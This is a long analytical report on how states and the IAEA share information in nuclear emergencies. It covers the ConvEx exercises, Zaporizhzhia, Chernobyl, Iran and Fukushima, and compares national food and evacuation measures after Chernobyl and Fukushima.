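A large radioactive release raises questions about food, medicine, weather, shipping and air travel that the IAEA cannot answer alone. The Joint Radiation Emergency Management Plan of the International Organizations divides the work among several bodies. The IAEA coordinates the plan, the World Health Organization (WHO) handles public health and medical care, the Food and Agriculture Organization handles food and farming, and the World Meteorological Organization arranges forecasts of where a plume will go. Each organisation builds its part into its own emergency procedures. All states, including those outside the two conventions, are invited to adopt arrangements compatible with the plan.

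In the example, the IEC could ask for a plume forecast before it had any estimate of the release. The forecasters would assume that the reactor releases one becquerel and calculate what fraction lands in each place. Suppose a town across the border would receive a trillionth of the release on each square metre of ground. If the accident state later estimates the release at 10<sup>15</sup> becquerels, the town can expect about 1,000 becquerels per square metre. The first forecast therefore shows who is in the plume's path and when it will arrive, but officials need an estimate of the release to judge whether anyone there needs protection.

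Measurements can then correct the forecast. The International Radiation Monitoring Information System (IRMIS) maps readings from national monitoring networks, including data from Europe's EURDEP platform, for countries to share. The agency depends on governments to supply the data, and the map is least useful where a country has few monitoring stations or has stopped sending their readings.

### What the ConvEx exercises test

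The IAEA tests these arrangements with Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, at three levels. In ConvEx-1, the IEC checks whether contact points receive a message, answer it promptly and can access USIE. This tests Article 7 most directly, because a listed contact point may not answer the telephone at night. In ConvEx-2, participants practise particular tasks, such as completing the forms, requesting assistance, forecasting an accident's course or informing the public. ConvEx-3 combines these tasks in a simulated severe emergency, with one country acting as the accident state.

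Romania hosted the first ConvEx-3 in 2005. Mexico followed in 2008, Morocco in 2013, Hungary in 2017 and the United Arab Emirates in 2021, according to the IAEA. Morocco's exercise simulated an attack with a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. In such an attack the police may be the first to respond, and there is no plant operator to supply data.

Romania hosted another exercise on 24 and 25 June 2025, which the IAEA (2025) described as the world's largest and most complex of its kind. It simulated a severe accident at the Cernavodă nuclear plant with a significant release of radioactive material. The exercise lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and ten international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025).

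Participants had to deal with threats to the plant's physical security and computers as well as the release. Romania's neighbours Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures, and press officers practised on a social media simulator. Teams from Bulgaria, Canada, France, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden and the United States measured radiation from the air and on the ground. They worked through the RANET register. By the end of 2024, 43 of the Assistance Convention's 129 parties had contributed to it, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025).

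The exercise also gave participants some practice with the joint plan. China's nuclear accident medical centre joined partly as a member of the WHO's radiation medicine network, according to China CDC's *“ConvEx-3 (2025)” International Nuclear Emergency Communication Exercise Successfully Concluded*.

An earlier ConvEx-2c exercise, also based on an accident at Cernavodă, was narrower. Teams from eight countries and the IAEA answered simulated requests for help. According to the IAEA, they surveyed the area from the air in the first hours after the release had stopped, then drove instruments over a wide area. The exercise tested whether foreign teams could produce usable measurements together. The 2025 exercise also tested decisions that governments have to make during a release, before anyone has a complete map of the contamination.

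On the closing day the IAEA called the exercise a success. Its announcement described what the participants had practised but gave no figures for how quickly they answered or how many messages contained errors. Without such figures, the number of participants is better evidence of interest in the system than of its speed. The agency planned to collect participants' comments in a final report for a conference in Riyadh that December.

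Exercises also cannot show whether a government would report an accident that it wanted to hide, which was the main difficulty at Chernobyl in 1986. They can find faults such as a wrong telephone number or a confusing form. The 2025 ConvEx exercise was intended to let parties to the two conventions test their preparedness for an accident that might affect other countries, according to Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI (2025). Romania had volunteered to be the accident state, and nobody doubted that it would report.

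### Two governments and one plant at Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on 4 March 2022, in fighting that set fire to a training building. Ukraine's nuclear regulator told the IAEA that radiation levels had not changed. Two days later the regulator reported that the plant's managers needed a Russian commander's approval even for technical decisions about the reactors. Telephone lines, email and fax to the plant had stopped working, and the regulator could reach the staff only over a poor mobile connection. The IEC still had a contact point in Kyiv, but one that was losing touch with the plant.

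Ukraine's regulator has continued to report to the IAEA on Zaporizhzhia, although it cannot inspect the plant. The IAEA counts Zaporizhzhia among the five nuclear sites in Ukraine where it keeps staff. Russia runs the plant through a company set up by Rosatom and gives the agency its own accounts of events there. In April 2026, the *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said that Russia's presence was preventing Ukraine's authorities from exercising effective regulatory control.

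The Early Notification Convention may require both governments to report a release, because Article 1 extends to companies under a state's "jurisdiction or control". Ukraine could report one because the plant belongs to it, and Russia could have to report one because it controls the operating company. This reading would avoid a gap in reporting without settling whose territory the plant stands on. However, neighbouring countries could receive two contradictory notifications, and the convention does not specify which the IEC should prefer.

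The agency gained its own source of information on 1 September 2022, when Grossi brought a team to the plant. IAEA staff have been stationed there in rotation since then. They can take radiation readings, talk to operators and inspect damage. When drones struck the site on 7 April 2024, the staff visited the affected places and confirmed that one strike had scorched the dome of a reactor building. The agency could report the damage to its members without relying on either government, though it did not say who had launched the drones.

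IAEA staff can see only what the Russian operators let them see. In early July 2023 Ukraine said that objects resembling explosives had been placed on the roofs of two reactor buildings. The IAEA asked for access, received it on 3 August and found no explosives. The inspection showed only that the roofs were clear that day, since someone could have removed any objects in the intervening month.

### The Chernobyl shelter, 2022 and 2025

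The Russian occupation of Chernobyl shows the value of resident staff. Troops took the site on 24 February 2022, and automatic instruments nearby soon recorded higher dose rates. Ukraine's regulator suggested that heavy vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil. The IAEA judged the readings too low to endanger the public, but had nobody there to investigate. Grossi reached the site with a team only in late April, after the troops had left.

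By February 2025 the agency had staff living at the site. Early on 14 February they heard an explosion and saw smoke and fire on the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch that covers the ruined reactor. A drone had pierced the arch's roof. The staff could report the time of the explosion and the visible damage within hours, and the agency announced that radiation levels inside and outside the arch were normal and stable. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The IAEA again confirmed the damage but did not identify the attacker.

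The early radiation readings were accurate but did not show how badly the arch was damaged. Insulation inside the roof smouldered for about three weeks, and firefighters cut more holes in the outer cladding to reach it. An IAEA mission later that year concluded that the structure had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, but that its load-bearing parts had no permanent damage. NucNet's *Security & Safety* reports that donors have backed plans for repairs that could cost €500 million.

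The strike probably did not meet the threshold in Article 1, because it caused no release likely to matter abroad. Other governments still knew about it the same morning, because Ukraine wanted them to know and the agency had witnesses.

### Iran's reports in 2025 and 2026

The IEC was in a weaker position when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Iran is a party to the Early Notification Convention, and its regulator stayed in contact with the centre. The regulator reported no increase in radiation outside the sites after successive attacks, including the American strikes of 22 June on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The IEC was handling these reports in the same week as the ConvEx-3 exercise in Romania.

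The agency had inspectors in Iran, but they could not visit the bombed sites during the fighting. It confirmed from satellite images that buildings had been hit and knew from earlier inspections what was inside them, but it could not measure contamination there itself. Grossi warned of possible radioactive and chemical contamination inside the Natanz plant, while agreeing that levels outside appeared normal.

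Iran's reports were plausible, partly because of the type of plant involved. Natanz and Fordow enriched uranium and had no reactors, so they did not contain the iodine-131 and caesium-137 that make a reactor accident dangerous at long range. A leak of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, is mainly a chemical danger to people nearby. Monitoring stations in other countries would probably not detect such a leak, so they would be of little use for checking Iran's reports.

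On 19 June an Israeli military spokesman said that Israel had struck Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power plant on the Gulf coast, but another official then called the statement a mistake. Instruments in other Gulf states would probably have detected a large release from the reactor, giving the IEC evidence independent of both sides. They would not have detected a near miss that released no radioactive material.

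Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA at the start of July 2025. The agency's inspectors left the country two days later, and some returned in August.

During the 2026 fighting, Iran's regulator also posted reports on the IAEA events site. On 1 April it reported a strike on a steel factory that used sealed radioactive sources in its measuring instruments. On 4 April it reported attacks on several petrochemical complexes in Khuzestan province, where similar instruments contained cobalt-60 and caesium-137. The same day it reported that a projectile had landed very close to the Bushehr plant's fence at about 08:30. The regulator attributed the attacks to Israel and the United States. NucNet reported that the head of the WHO warned about the safety of Iran's nuclear facilities after reports of another strike at Bushehr.

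All three Iranian reports appeared on the date given for the attack, while most of the recent peacetime reports on the same site took weeks or months. The Iranian reports carried no severity rating, so the regulator had less to work out before publishing. It also had a motive to publish quickly because, unlike a government that has caused an accident and may want to keep it quiet, one whose plants are under attack can gain sympathy by reporting every near miss, including events that the convention does not cover.

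That motive makes silence less likely and exaggeration more likely. The Bushehr report came from the plant's operator through the Iranian regulator, and the website's disclaimer says the national authorities are responsible for the content. The entry therefore records what Iran reported, and its presence on an IAEA website does not confirm that the projectile landed where Iran said it did.

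## Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: Japan's reporting and the IAEA's role

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water cut off most of the plant's power, and three reactors melted down over the next four days. Japan, a party to the Early Notification Convention, began reporting the accident on 11 March, unlike the Soviet Union, which did not report the Chernobyl accident the day it happened in 1986. Foreign governments still criticised parts of Japan's conduct, and journalists complained about the IAEA.

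The emergency-response volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, published in 2015, records in detail the messages between Japan and the agency. About 180 experts from 42 countries worked on the full report, but Japan supplied much of the information, and the IAEA was partly judging its own conduct.

### The first messages

The IAEA made the first contact. One of its earthquake specialists alerted the duty manager 56 minutes after the earthquake, because four nuclear plants stood on the affected coast. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre (IEC) then contacted the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), Japan's nuclear regulator and one of the country's contact points under the convention. NISA's first formal message mentioned only the Onagawa plant, up the coast from Fukushima Daiichi.

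The table gives Japanese times, which are nine hours ahead of the IAEA's. The times of the emergency declaration and the explosions come from Koschier's *Krisenmanagement in kerntechnischen Notfällen* (2022), an Austrian secondary-school paper that draws on reports by the IAEA and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

| Japanese time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 14:46 | Earthquake |
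| 16:21 | The IEC contacts NISA |
| 17:06 | The IEC posts its first alert to governments |
| 17:45 | NISA's first formal message mentions only Onagawa |
| 18:45 | NISA's second message mentions Fukushima Daiichi |
| 19:03 | Japan declares a nuclear emergency |
| 12 March, 05:02 | The IEC issues its first status report |
| 09:41 | Japan rates the event at Units 1 and 2 at level 3 |
| 15:36 | Hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 |
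| 18:43 | The IEC sends all contact points an update on the explosion |
| 13 March, 00:05 | Japan raises Unit 1 to level 4 |
| 14 March, 11:01 | Explosion at Unit 3 |
| 11:45 | The IEC confirms the explosion to all contact points |
| 15 March, 06:14 | Another explosion at the plant; pressure in Unit 2 collapses |
| 14:10 | The IEC reports high radiation levels outside the plant |
| 18 March | Japan rates Units 1, 2 and 3 at level 5 |
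| 12 April | Japan rates the whole accident at level 7 |

NISA named Fukushima Daiichi in a message to the IAEA 18 minutes before Japan declared an emergency. Six minutes before that message arrived, the IEC had already asked meteorologists to forecast where any release from the plant would go.

Later updates varied in speed. The IEC took just over three hours to report the first explosion and 44 minutes to report the one at Unit 3. Almost eight hours passed between the collapse of pressure in Unit 2 and the message about high radiation outside the plant. These intervals include any delay in both Tokyo and Vienna, so they do not measure how quickly Japan reported.

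Meanwhile, workers were trying to vent the reactors to relieve the pressure. They needed more than five hours to open the valves at Unit 1 on 12 March. They opened the valves at Unit 3 the next day, but their attempts to vent Unit 2 failed.

The severity ratings also caused confusion. Japan rated the reactors separately and raised the ratings several times, which alarmed the public each time, and some foreign authorities disputed them. The rise to level 7 in April followed an estimate of how much radioactive material had already escaped, not a sudden increase in danger at the plant. The largest release over land had taken place on 15 March.

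### What Japan did not know

The loss of power disabled the instruments that normally showed the reactors' condition. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a device that cools a reactor by turning its steam back into water. According to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), the plant's emergency headquarters did not learn that staff in the control room generally believed the condenser was not working. Information also passed poorly among the 27 people at the headquarters table, including the plant's director.

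The headquarters expected Unit 2's fuel to be uncovered first, at about 21:40 on the first evening. According to Koschier, however, Unit 1 failed first and Unit 2 remained stable until 14 March. If Japan had sent the IAEA the plant's best forecast that evening, the forecast would have been wrong about which reactor would fail first.

Measurements outside the plant were also scarce. Fukushima Prefecture had 23 monitoring posts within about five kilometres of the plant, but only one still worked after the earthquake and tsunami. Its 12 monitoring vehicles ran out of fuel, and their crews abandoned them. The first readings, taken on the morning of 12 March, included figures written by hand on a photocopied map. Japan published the readings the next day.

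All of the radioactive material escaped by routes the plant was not monitoring. According to the IAEA, it was still unclear a year later how the releases had happened. In the first days, Japan therefore had no reliable estimate of the type and amount of material released (the source term) to give its neighbours.

### The SPEEDI forecasts

Japan had a computer model for forecasting doses around a damaged plant, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI). The model was supposed to receive an estimate of the radioactive release (the source term) from another system, which could not provide one after the plant lost power. Technicians ran the model with assumed releases, but the government did not use the results to order evacuations. Officials decided that "the accident is not a situation where SPEEDI can be used".

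On 23 March the government published a map of estimated doses from 12 to 24 March, based on measurements taken after the first evacuations. On 26 April it released a forecast for the evening of 12 March, which technicians had made just before the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. The forecast assumed a standard unit of release, so it showed where material would go but not the actual doses.

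Some evacuees had gone to a shelter north-west of the plant, in an area that later proved heavily contaminated. Critics claimed the government could have spared people this exposure by publishing the SPEEDI results. The IAEA rejects the claim because the map released on 23 March did not exist on 12 March, and the earlier forecast did not show real doses. The wind also turned 180 degrees on 15 March, during the largest release over land, so an escape route chosen from a forecast could have led people into the plume.

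These are good reasons not to plan evacuation routes with SPEEDI, but weaker reasons to wait more than six weeks to publish the 12 March forecast, which the government could have released with an explanation of its limits. Japan's emergency plans did not specify whether to publish such results.

The delay probably hurt foreign governments less than it hurt the Japanese public. At the IAEA's request, weather centres in Tokyo, Beijing and Obninsk in Russia made their own forecasts, also assuming a unit release. The IEC posted the first of these on its protected website for governments early on 13 March and added new ones at least daily. The forecasts were coarser than a local model's, but they could show other countries whether the wind was blowing towards them.

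### The discharge of contaminated water

On 4 April TEPCO began discharging about 10,000 tonnes of weakly radioactive water into the sea to make room for highly radioactive water from the damaged reactors. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, a Japanese government inquiry, reported that the discharge drew criticism from neighbouring countries and others further away.

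TEPCO chose when to start this release and could measure the water first, so Japan was able to tell other countries the time, quantity and contents in advance. Neighbouring governments had reason to want that warning even if the water was unlikely to harm their countries, because they would have to answer questions about fishing and seafood.

The Early Notification Convention gives Japan's neighbours only limited support. It does not require a government to seek its neighbours' consent before a discharge, and Japan could argue that the Pacific would dilute the water until it had no radiological safety significance for any other state. But Article 5 requires a state that has given notice of an accident under Article 1 to report the accident's foreseeable development, and a planned discharge fits that description well.

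### Whether Japan met Articles 2 and 5

The IAEA writes that Japan provided its information in accordance with Article 3 of the Early Notification Convention, which covers voluntary notification of accidents outside Article 1. If Article 3 was the right basis, Articles 2 and 5 did not bind Japan.

The plant's location lends some support to this view. It faces the Pacific, and the nearest foreign territory is hundreds of kilometres away. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR) later judged that doses to the public from the accident were generally low or very low.

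But nobody knew this in March, and Article 1 applies if a release may cross a border and "could be" significant for another state. Three reactors without normal cooling seem to meet that test. The duty probably arose by the morning of 12 March, when workers were preparing to vent Unit 1. Japan had notified the IAEA by then.

On this reading, Japan performed the first duty in Article 2 reasonably well. It named Fukushima Daiichi to the IAEA about three hours after the tsunami, although the agency had to contact Japan first. Its record on the second duty, to supply detailed data promptly, was mixed. The IEC's status reports first covered radiation levels on and off the site on 16 March, four days after the first outdoor measurements. They added data on food and water on 20 March and on ground contamination on 21 March. Some of this delay may have occurred at the IAEA in Vienna.

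Article 5 requires only the data "then available", which excuses the missing source term. The SPEEDI forecasts are harder to excuse, because the article's list of required data includes the predicted behaviour of the release over time. If Japan kept the forecast of 12 March from the IAEA until April, it probably failed to meet that requirement. There is much less doubt that Japan met its duty to keep sending updates. It sent the agency more than 950 messages in all and made its last formal report under the notification procedure on 13 September.

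Other governments also needed information to advise their citizens and troops in Japan, including about 25,000 US troops. The convention hardly addresses this need. These people could be in danger even if no significant release reached their home countries. Foreign governments' advice to them sometimes differed from Japan's.

### Why the IAEA mostly relayed Japanese statements

In 2011 the IAEA's four tasks in a nuclear emergency were to exchange official information with governments, inform the public, arrange help on request and coordinate the work of other international organisations. Governments had not asked it to forecast how an accident would develop or judge its likely consequences. Its public statements explained the technical terms and the latest measurements but left out such forecasts.

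The agency also depended on Japan's official contact points, which included NISA and the foreign ministry. The health ministry and the emergency headquarters at the Prime Minister's Office were not contact points, though both had important roles in the response. The headquarters published information that mattered to other countries but did not at first send it to the IAEA. Much of what the agency received on the first day was the prime minister's press releases in Japanese, which agency staff translated themselves.

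Contact points under other agreements worked separately. Japan's health ministry notified the WHO's regional office within a few hours, and the WHO told all its members in the region. A government could therefore hear about the accident from two international organisations, with information from different Japanese ministries.

NISA had too few people to inform the public around the clock, and four of its officials served as spokesperson within two days. According to the IAEA, NISA did not seem familiar enough with IAEA reporting procedures. Many countries also did not acknowledge the IEC's first alert, so IEC staff had to telephone them to check that they had seen it.

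Journalists expected more from the IAEA than it gave them. Some complained that it did not hold a press conference until 14 March, three days after the tsunami. Its websites also crashed during the first weekend because so many people were trying to visit them.

Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Japanese director general, visited Tokyo from 17 to 19 March. He pressed the government to provide timely official information, and the prime minister promised the highest level of transparency. The agency stationed liaison officers in Tokyo and says this improved communication. On 21 March, Amano told the Board of Governors that the agency was "working at full stretch" and doing everything it could to supply accurate information.

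In his answer, he defended the agency's effort but did not meet the demand for an independent assessment of the danger. The IAEA later explained that journalists and the public had wanted answers it could not always give without exceeding its mandate.

The agency was doing more analysis than its public statements might suggest. On 15 March Amano set up teams to study the reactors' condition and the radiological consequences, with help from experts in Argentina, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and South Korea. Two days later the IEC made its own estimate of the source term and asked a weather centre in Montreal for more detailed forecasts around the plant. It shared the results with governments on 24 March.

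UNSCEAR's secretariat had moved faster, and by about 12 March it had prepared a briefing for officials at the United Nations Environment Programme on the plant's status and possible scenarios. Such a briefing could be rough and still be useful for internal planning. But its existence suggests that the IAEA's mandate, as well as the shortage of data, was a major reason the agency said nothing about possible outcomes.

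### Offers of help

Japan did not invoke the Assistance Convention, and nobody used the RANET register. The IAEA offered help on 11 and 12 March. On 15 March Japan asked the agency to send experts in environmental monitoring and the health effects of radiation. The IEC also passed on a Japanese request to the United States and France for robots and remotely controlled vehicles to work where radiation was high.

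Most help came directly from other governments. By September, 163 countries and 43 international organisations had offered equipment and materials, but Japan had no procedure for receiving them. Officials struggled to identify what they needed, find storage and learn when deliveries would arrive. They declined equipment that required training and supplies Japan already had, such as stable iodine.

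Japan later proposed expanding RANET to cover help with stabilising a damaged plant and to let private companies register equipment. At the time, the register was better suited to finding a radiation source or measuring contamination than to cooling a reactor. The IAEA adopted part of the proposal.

### The 2011 Action Plan and the IAEA's new task

The IAEA's members agreed to expand its role just over six months after the accident began. Its Board approved an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety on 13 September 2011, and the General Conference endorsed it on 22 September, according to a note in the published plan. The IAEA (2012) traces the draft partly to a ministerial conference that June and says all 151 member states endorsed the plan.

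The plan asks the agency to tell governments and the public about an emergency's potential consequences. This includes analysing the available information and producing a "prognosis of possible scenarios". In 2013 the General Conference clarified that the task covers all nuclear and radiological emergencies, not only accidents at power plants.

Suppose a reactor loses all cooling and its operators don't know whether they can restore it. Under the new role, the IAEA could describe one scenario in which cooling returns before the fuel melts, and another in which the fuel melts and the containment leaks the next morning. It could add a plume forecast to the second. A neighbouring government could then prepare to distribute iodine tablets before knowing which scenario would occur.

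The plan did not give the IAEA a right to demand data from the plant. The prognosis must be based on evidence, scientific knowledge and "the capabilities of Member States", so the agency still relies on governments for much of its information and expertise. At Fukushima, even the people inside the plant misjudged which reactor would fail first. A set of scenarios can allow for such errors better than a single forecast, but governments cannot use it to determine how much material has escaped.

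Some countries called the Action Plan "timid", according to Lynch's *Atomic Agency Agrees to 'Watered-down' Nuclear Safety Tests* (2011). They wanted stricter safety controls on power plants, so their objection was not mainly to the agency's role in emergencies. Four years later, the IAEA said the plan had produced concrete results and made nuclear facilities safer, as Kraev reported in *Post-Fukushima Action Plan Has Delivered Concrete Results, Says IAEA* (2015). This was the agency's own assessment of a plan with 12 areas of work, so it is little evidence of how well the IAEA could forecast an accident.

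No reactor accident on the scale of Fukushima has since tested the agency's forecasting role. The agency has spoken more freely about possible dangers, as in Grossi's 2025 warning about the bombed Natanz plant. But that warning relied on earlier inspections, and it is harder to predict when a damaged reactor will release radioactive material and how much.

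## Different protective measures from the same information: Chernobyl and Fukushima

A government that receives a prompt and accurate warning must still decide how to respond, and the Early Notification Convention leaves that decision to each country. After both Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, governments with much the same evidence gave people different advice about what to eat and where it was safe to stay.

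### Milk, vegetables and iodine in 1986

Hardly any country had workable rules for an accident that contaminated a whole continent, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022). Some governments only increased their monitoring, while others banned foods. The table draws mainly on surveys by Paul Gray of the European Commission, in *Chernobyl: A Policy Response Study* (1991), and by Morrey, Brown and colleagues at Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, in *A Preliminary Assessment of the Radiological Impact of the Chernobyl Reactor Accident* (1987). Limits are in becquerels per litre (Bq/l).

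| Country | Fresh milk | Vegetables | Iodine for the thyroid | Grazing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Recommended limit of 500 Bq/l of iodine-131 | Some sales bans | None | Cattle indoors in some areas |
| Austria | Limit of 370 Bq/l of iodine-131 from 2 May | Ban on leafy vegetables grown outdoors, 4 to 20 May | None | Ban on fresh fodder for dairy cattle from 7 May |
| France | No restriction | Some sales bans | None | No restriction |
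| Italy | Some supplies restricted | Sales bans | None | Cattle indoors in some areas |
| Poland | Ban on selling milk from grass-fed cows | No ban listed | Iodine solution for children | Covered by the milk ban |
| United Kingdom | No restriction | No ban | None | No rule for dairy cows; later limits on moving and slaughtering sheep |

The Polish entries for milk and iodine come from the Los Angeles Times (1986). The West German limit comes from BGE, Germany's radioactive waste company, which adds that several federal states set much stricter limits. Finland and Sweden, by contrast, allowed 2,000 Bq/l. Some rules were largely ignored, including Austria's fodder ban, which farmers disregarded, according to Gray, because they had too little other feed.

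On 6 May the European Commission recommended that member states accept each other's milk if it contained no more than 500 Bq/l of iodine-131. This limit would halve after ten days and again after another ten. Governments were slow to compare their other limits. On 1 July a British minister told parliament that nobody had officially notified Britain of the levels used elsewhere in the Community (Hansard (1986)).

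### Milk on either side of a border

Suppose that in early May a farm near the Austrian-Bavarian border produces milk with 450 Bq/l of iodine-131. A Bavarian dairy that follows the West German recommendation can sell the milk, but an Austrian dairy cannot.

A one-year-old child drinks 0.7 litres of this milk a day. If the iodine in the milk halves every eight days through radioactive decay, the child's total intake equals the first day's intake multiplied by 8/ln 2, or about 11.5 days:

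450 × 0.7 × 11.5 ≈ 3,600 becquerels

Each becquerel of iodine-131 gives a one-year-old's thyroid about 0.0036 millisieverts, so the thyroid receives about 13 millisieverts. Weighted for its effect on the whole body, this is about 0.65 millisieverts, or a little over three months of natural radiation.

A child drinking milk that started at the Austrian limit would receive a thyroid dose of about 11 millisieverts, compared with about 15 for milk that started at the West German limit. The European Community's radiation experts later chose a thyroid dose of 50 millisieverts as the level below which protective measures were not justified. The gap between the two countries' limits therefore made little difference to the child, although it was large enough for a lorry to be stopped at the border.

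Keeping cows off the grass mattered much more. *Chernobyl's Other Legacy* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) reports that iodine-131 in milk peaked at about 100 Bq/l on the West German side of Lake Constance, where farmers did this, and at about 1,000 Bq/l on the Swiss side, where cows grazed on fresh fallout. By the same calculation, a child would receive about 3 millisieverts to the thyroid from the German milk and 29 from the Swiss.

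### Whether the measures matched the danger

Hohenemser and Renn compared estimates of how much of the first year's radiation dose each country had avoided. Austria avoided 50 per cent and West Germany about 30 per cent, while the United Kingdom avoided 1 per cent and France very little. Countries with more fallout generally did more to reduce the dose, with a correlation of 0.70, so much of the variation between countries was a reasonable response to different levels of danger. National averages do not show local failures, however, such as the lack of special measures for milk in Alpine areas of France and Switzerland where fallout was high.

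In the same comparison, countries that got more of their electricity from nuclear power tended to avoid a smaller share of the dose, perhaps because their governments did not want to alarm people about reactors. However, the correlation was only 0.36, and further analysis suggested that nuclear power had no effect separate from those of fallout and public opposition. The dose estimates could also be wrong by a factor of three.

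According to Morrey and colleagues, the measures reduced the total dose across the Community by only about 5 per cent. They helped the most exposed people much more and may have halved their doses in Greece and Italy.

### Limits on imported food after Chernobyl

By late May caesium had replaced iodine as the main concern. The Community's experts recommended a limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram for imported food. On 30 May ministers chose lower limits of 370 for milk and baby food and 600 for everything else, partly because trading partners had set low limits. The United States had set a limit of 370 two weeks earlier.

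Some countries with almost no fallout set some of the strictest limits on radioactivity in food. The Philippines allowed only 22 becquerels per kilogram in milk powder. Several Asian and Pacific countries set limits well below the natural radioactivity of the foods themselves. Gray points out that these countries could easily replace European food with supplies from Australia, New Zealand or Japan, so a strict limit cost them little. Most of them acted several months after the accident, when they already had plenty of information.

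In 1989 the Codex Alimentarius, the food standards programme of the WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization, agreed on guideline levels for radioactivity in internationally traded food. The level for caesium was 1,000 becquerels per kilogram, the figure the Community's experts had recommended three years earlier. Countries remained free to set lower limits. Ukraine did so in 1997, abandoning the levels it had shared with Russia and Belarus.

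### Japan's 20 kilometres and America's 50 miles

On the evening of 12 March 2011, Japan ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of Fukushima Daiichi to leave. On 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. A day later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised US citizens within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of the plant to leave.

The American and Japanese governments had different dose criteria. American guidelines recommended evacuation if people were expected to receive 10 millisieverts over four days. Japan's guidelines recommended sheltering at 10 millisieverts and evacuation at 50. If both governments had accepted a forecast of 20 millisieverts for the same town, American officials would have told people to leave and Japanese officials would have told them to stay indoors.

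They also made different assumptions about the source term. The NRC had few reliable data from the plant, so its staff modelled a severe release from several damaged units. The model included spent fuel, which operators keep in pools of water after removing it from a reactor. On 16 March the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress that the pool at Unit 4 had lost all its water. Without water the fuel could overheat and release large amounts of caesium, and the pool was outside the reactor's containment. On these assumptions, doses could exceed the American threshold as far as 50 miles from the plant.

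In fact the pool still held water, and later inspections found its fuel largely intact. Aerial surveys showed that the worst contamination lay in a strip running north-west from the plant. Parts of this strip were well beyond 20 kilometres, so the Japanese circle was too small in that direction. On 22 April Japan told people in those areas, including the village of Iitate, to leave because they could receive 20 millisieverts within a year. Most of the land inside the American circle had far less contamination, so that circle was too large in most other directions. In October 2011 the United States narrowed its advice to roughly the areas that Japan had evacuated.

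The American advice was still defensible when the NRC gave it. Nobody could rule out a much larger release, and relatively few Americans had to move. Japan had to consider all the residents, about 78,000 within 20 kilometres of the plant and about two million within 50 miles. Evacuating the 50-mile zone would also have been dangerous, as dozens of hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during or soon after the evacuation of the 20-kilometre zone. Even with identical forecasts, the two governments could reasonably have chosen different distances.

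The disadvantage was that Japanese families 60 kilometres from the plant could hear one government call their area safe while another told its citizens to leave.

### Embassies and food bans after Fukushima

Foreign governments also disagreed about Tokyo, more than 200 kilometres from the plant. On 13 March, France advised its citizens to leave the Tokyo area unless they had a pressing reason to stay. Germany, Austria and Switzerland temporarily moved embassy work to Osaka. Britain's embassy stayed open in Tokyo, and the government's chief scientific adviser saw no need for people to leave the city. Britain nevertheless adopted the American 80-kilometre distance as an extra precaution, which suggests that governments were paying attention to each other's decisions as well as to conditions at the reactor.

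Fifty-five countries and regions restricted Japanese food, and these restrictions lasted much longer than the travel advice. The United States lifted its restrictions in 2021, the United Kingdom in 2022 and the European Union in August 2023. In 2012, Japan had tightened its own limit for caesium in most foods to 100 becquerels per kilogram, a tenth of the Codex level, but some importers still restricted its food. South Korea banned all fish from eight prefectures in 2013. Japan challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and won the first ruling, but lost on appeal in 2019.

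New bans followed after the plant's operator began releasing treated water into the Pacific on 24 August 2023. The treatment removes most radionuclides but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so the operator dilutes the water before releasing it. The IAEA had concluded in July that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. China banned all Japanese seafood the day the release began, Hong Kong banned seafood from ten prefectures, and Russia followed China in October. China agreed in June 2025 to resume imports from most of Japan, but stopped them again in November during a dispute over Taiwan.

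Missing information can explain some of the bans of March 2011, but it does not explain those of 2023 well, because Japan had announced the release more than two years in advance and the IAEA had reviewed it. China's decision in November 2025 suggests that wider political relations also mattered, although China had objected to the release on safety grounds too.

### What the differences cost

Some differences in protective measures are sensible even when every government has the same data. Reindeer meat is a staple for some northern communities and a rarity elsewhere, so a single limit for it would suit few countries. Countries where cows are still indoors need no grazing ban. A country with plenty of other food can also be stricter than one that would face shortages.

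Other differences had little to do with people's safety. After the 1986 harvest, Greece had about 60,000 tonnes of durum wheat above the 600-becquerel limit. Most of the caesium was on the outside of the grain, so semolina milled from the wheat was well below the limit. But Italian pasta makers bought the wheat unmilled, and Italian law did not allow it in, so Greece had to make special arrangements to mill it.

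Western European governments put their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly for contaminated food. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation, partly arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary. The wide range of national limits on contamination in food made that argument easier, because a government that had destroyed crops would have to explain why a neighbour had let people eat similar ones.

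The effect on public trust is harder to measure. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that the variety of measures confused people and made it hard for national authorities to remain credible. Officials in some countries advised people to wash leafy vegetables, expecting such mild advice to do no harm, but shoppers stopped buying them. Hohenemser and Renn report that 63 per cent of French people believed their government was not telling the truth about the accident. Such polls cannot separate the effect of conflicting foreign measures from that of a government's own statements. In southern West Germany, though, local officials published measurements that plainly contradicted the national government's assurances.

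### The HERCA-WENRA approach

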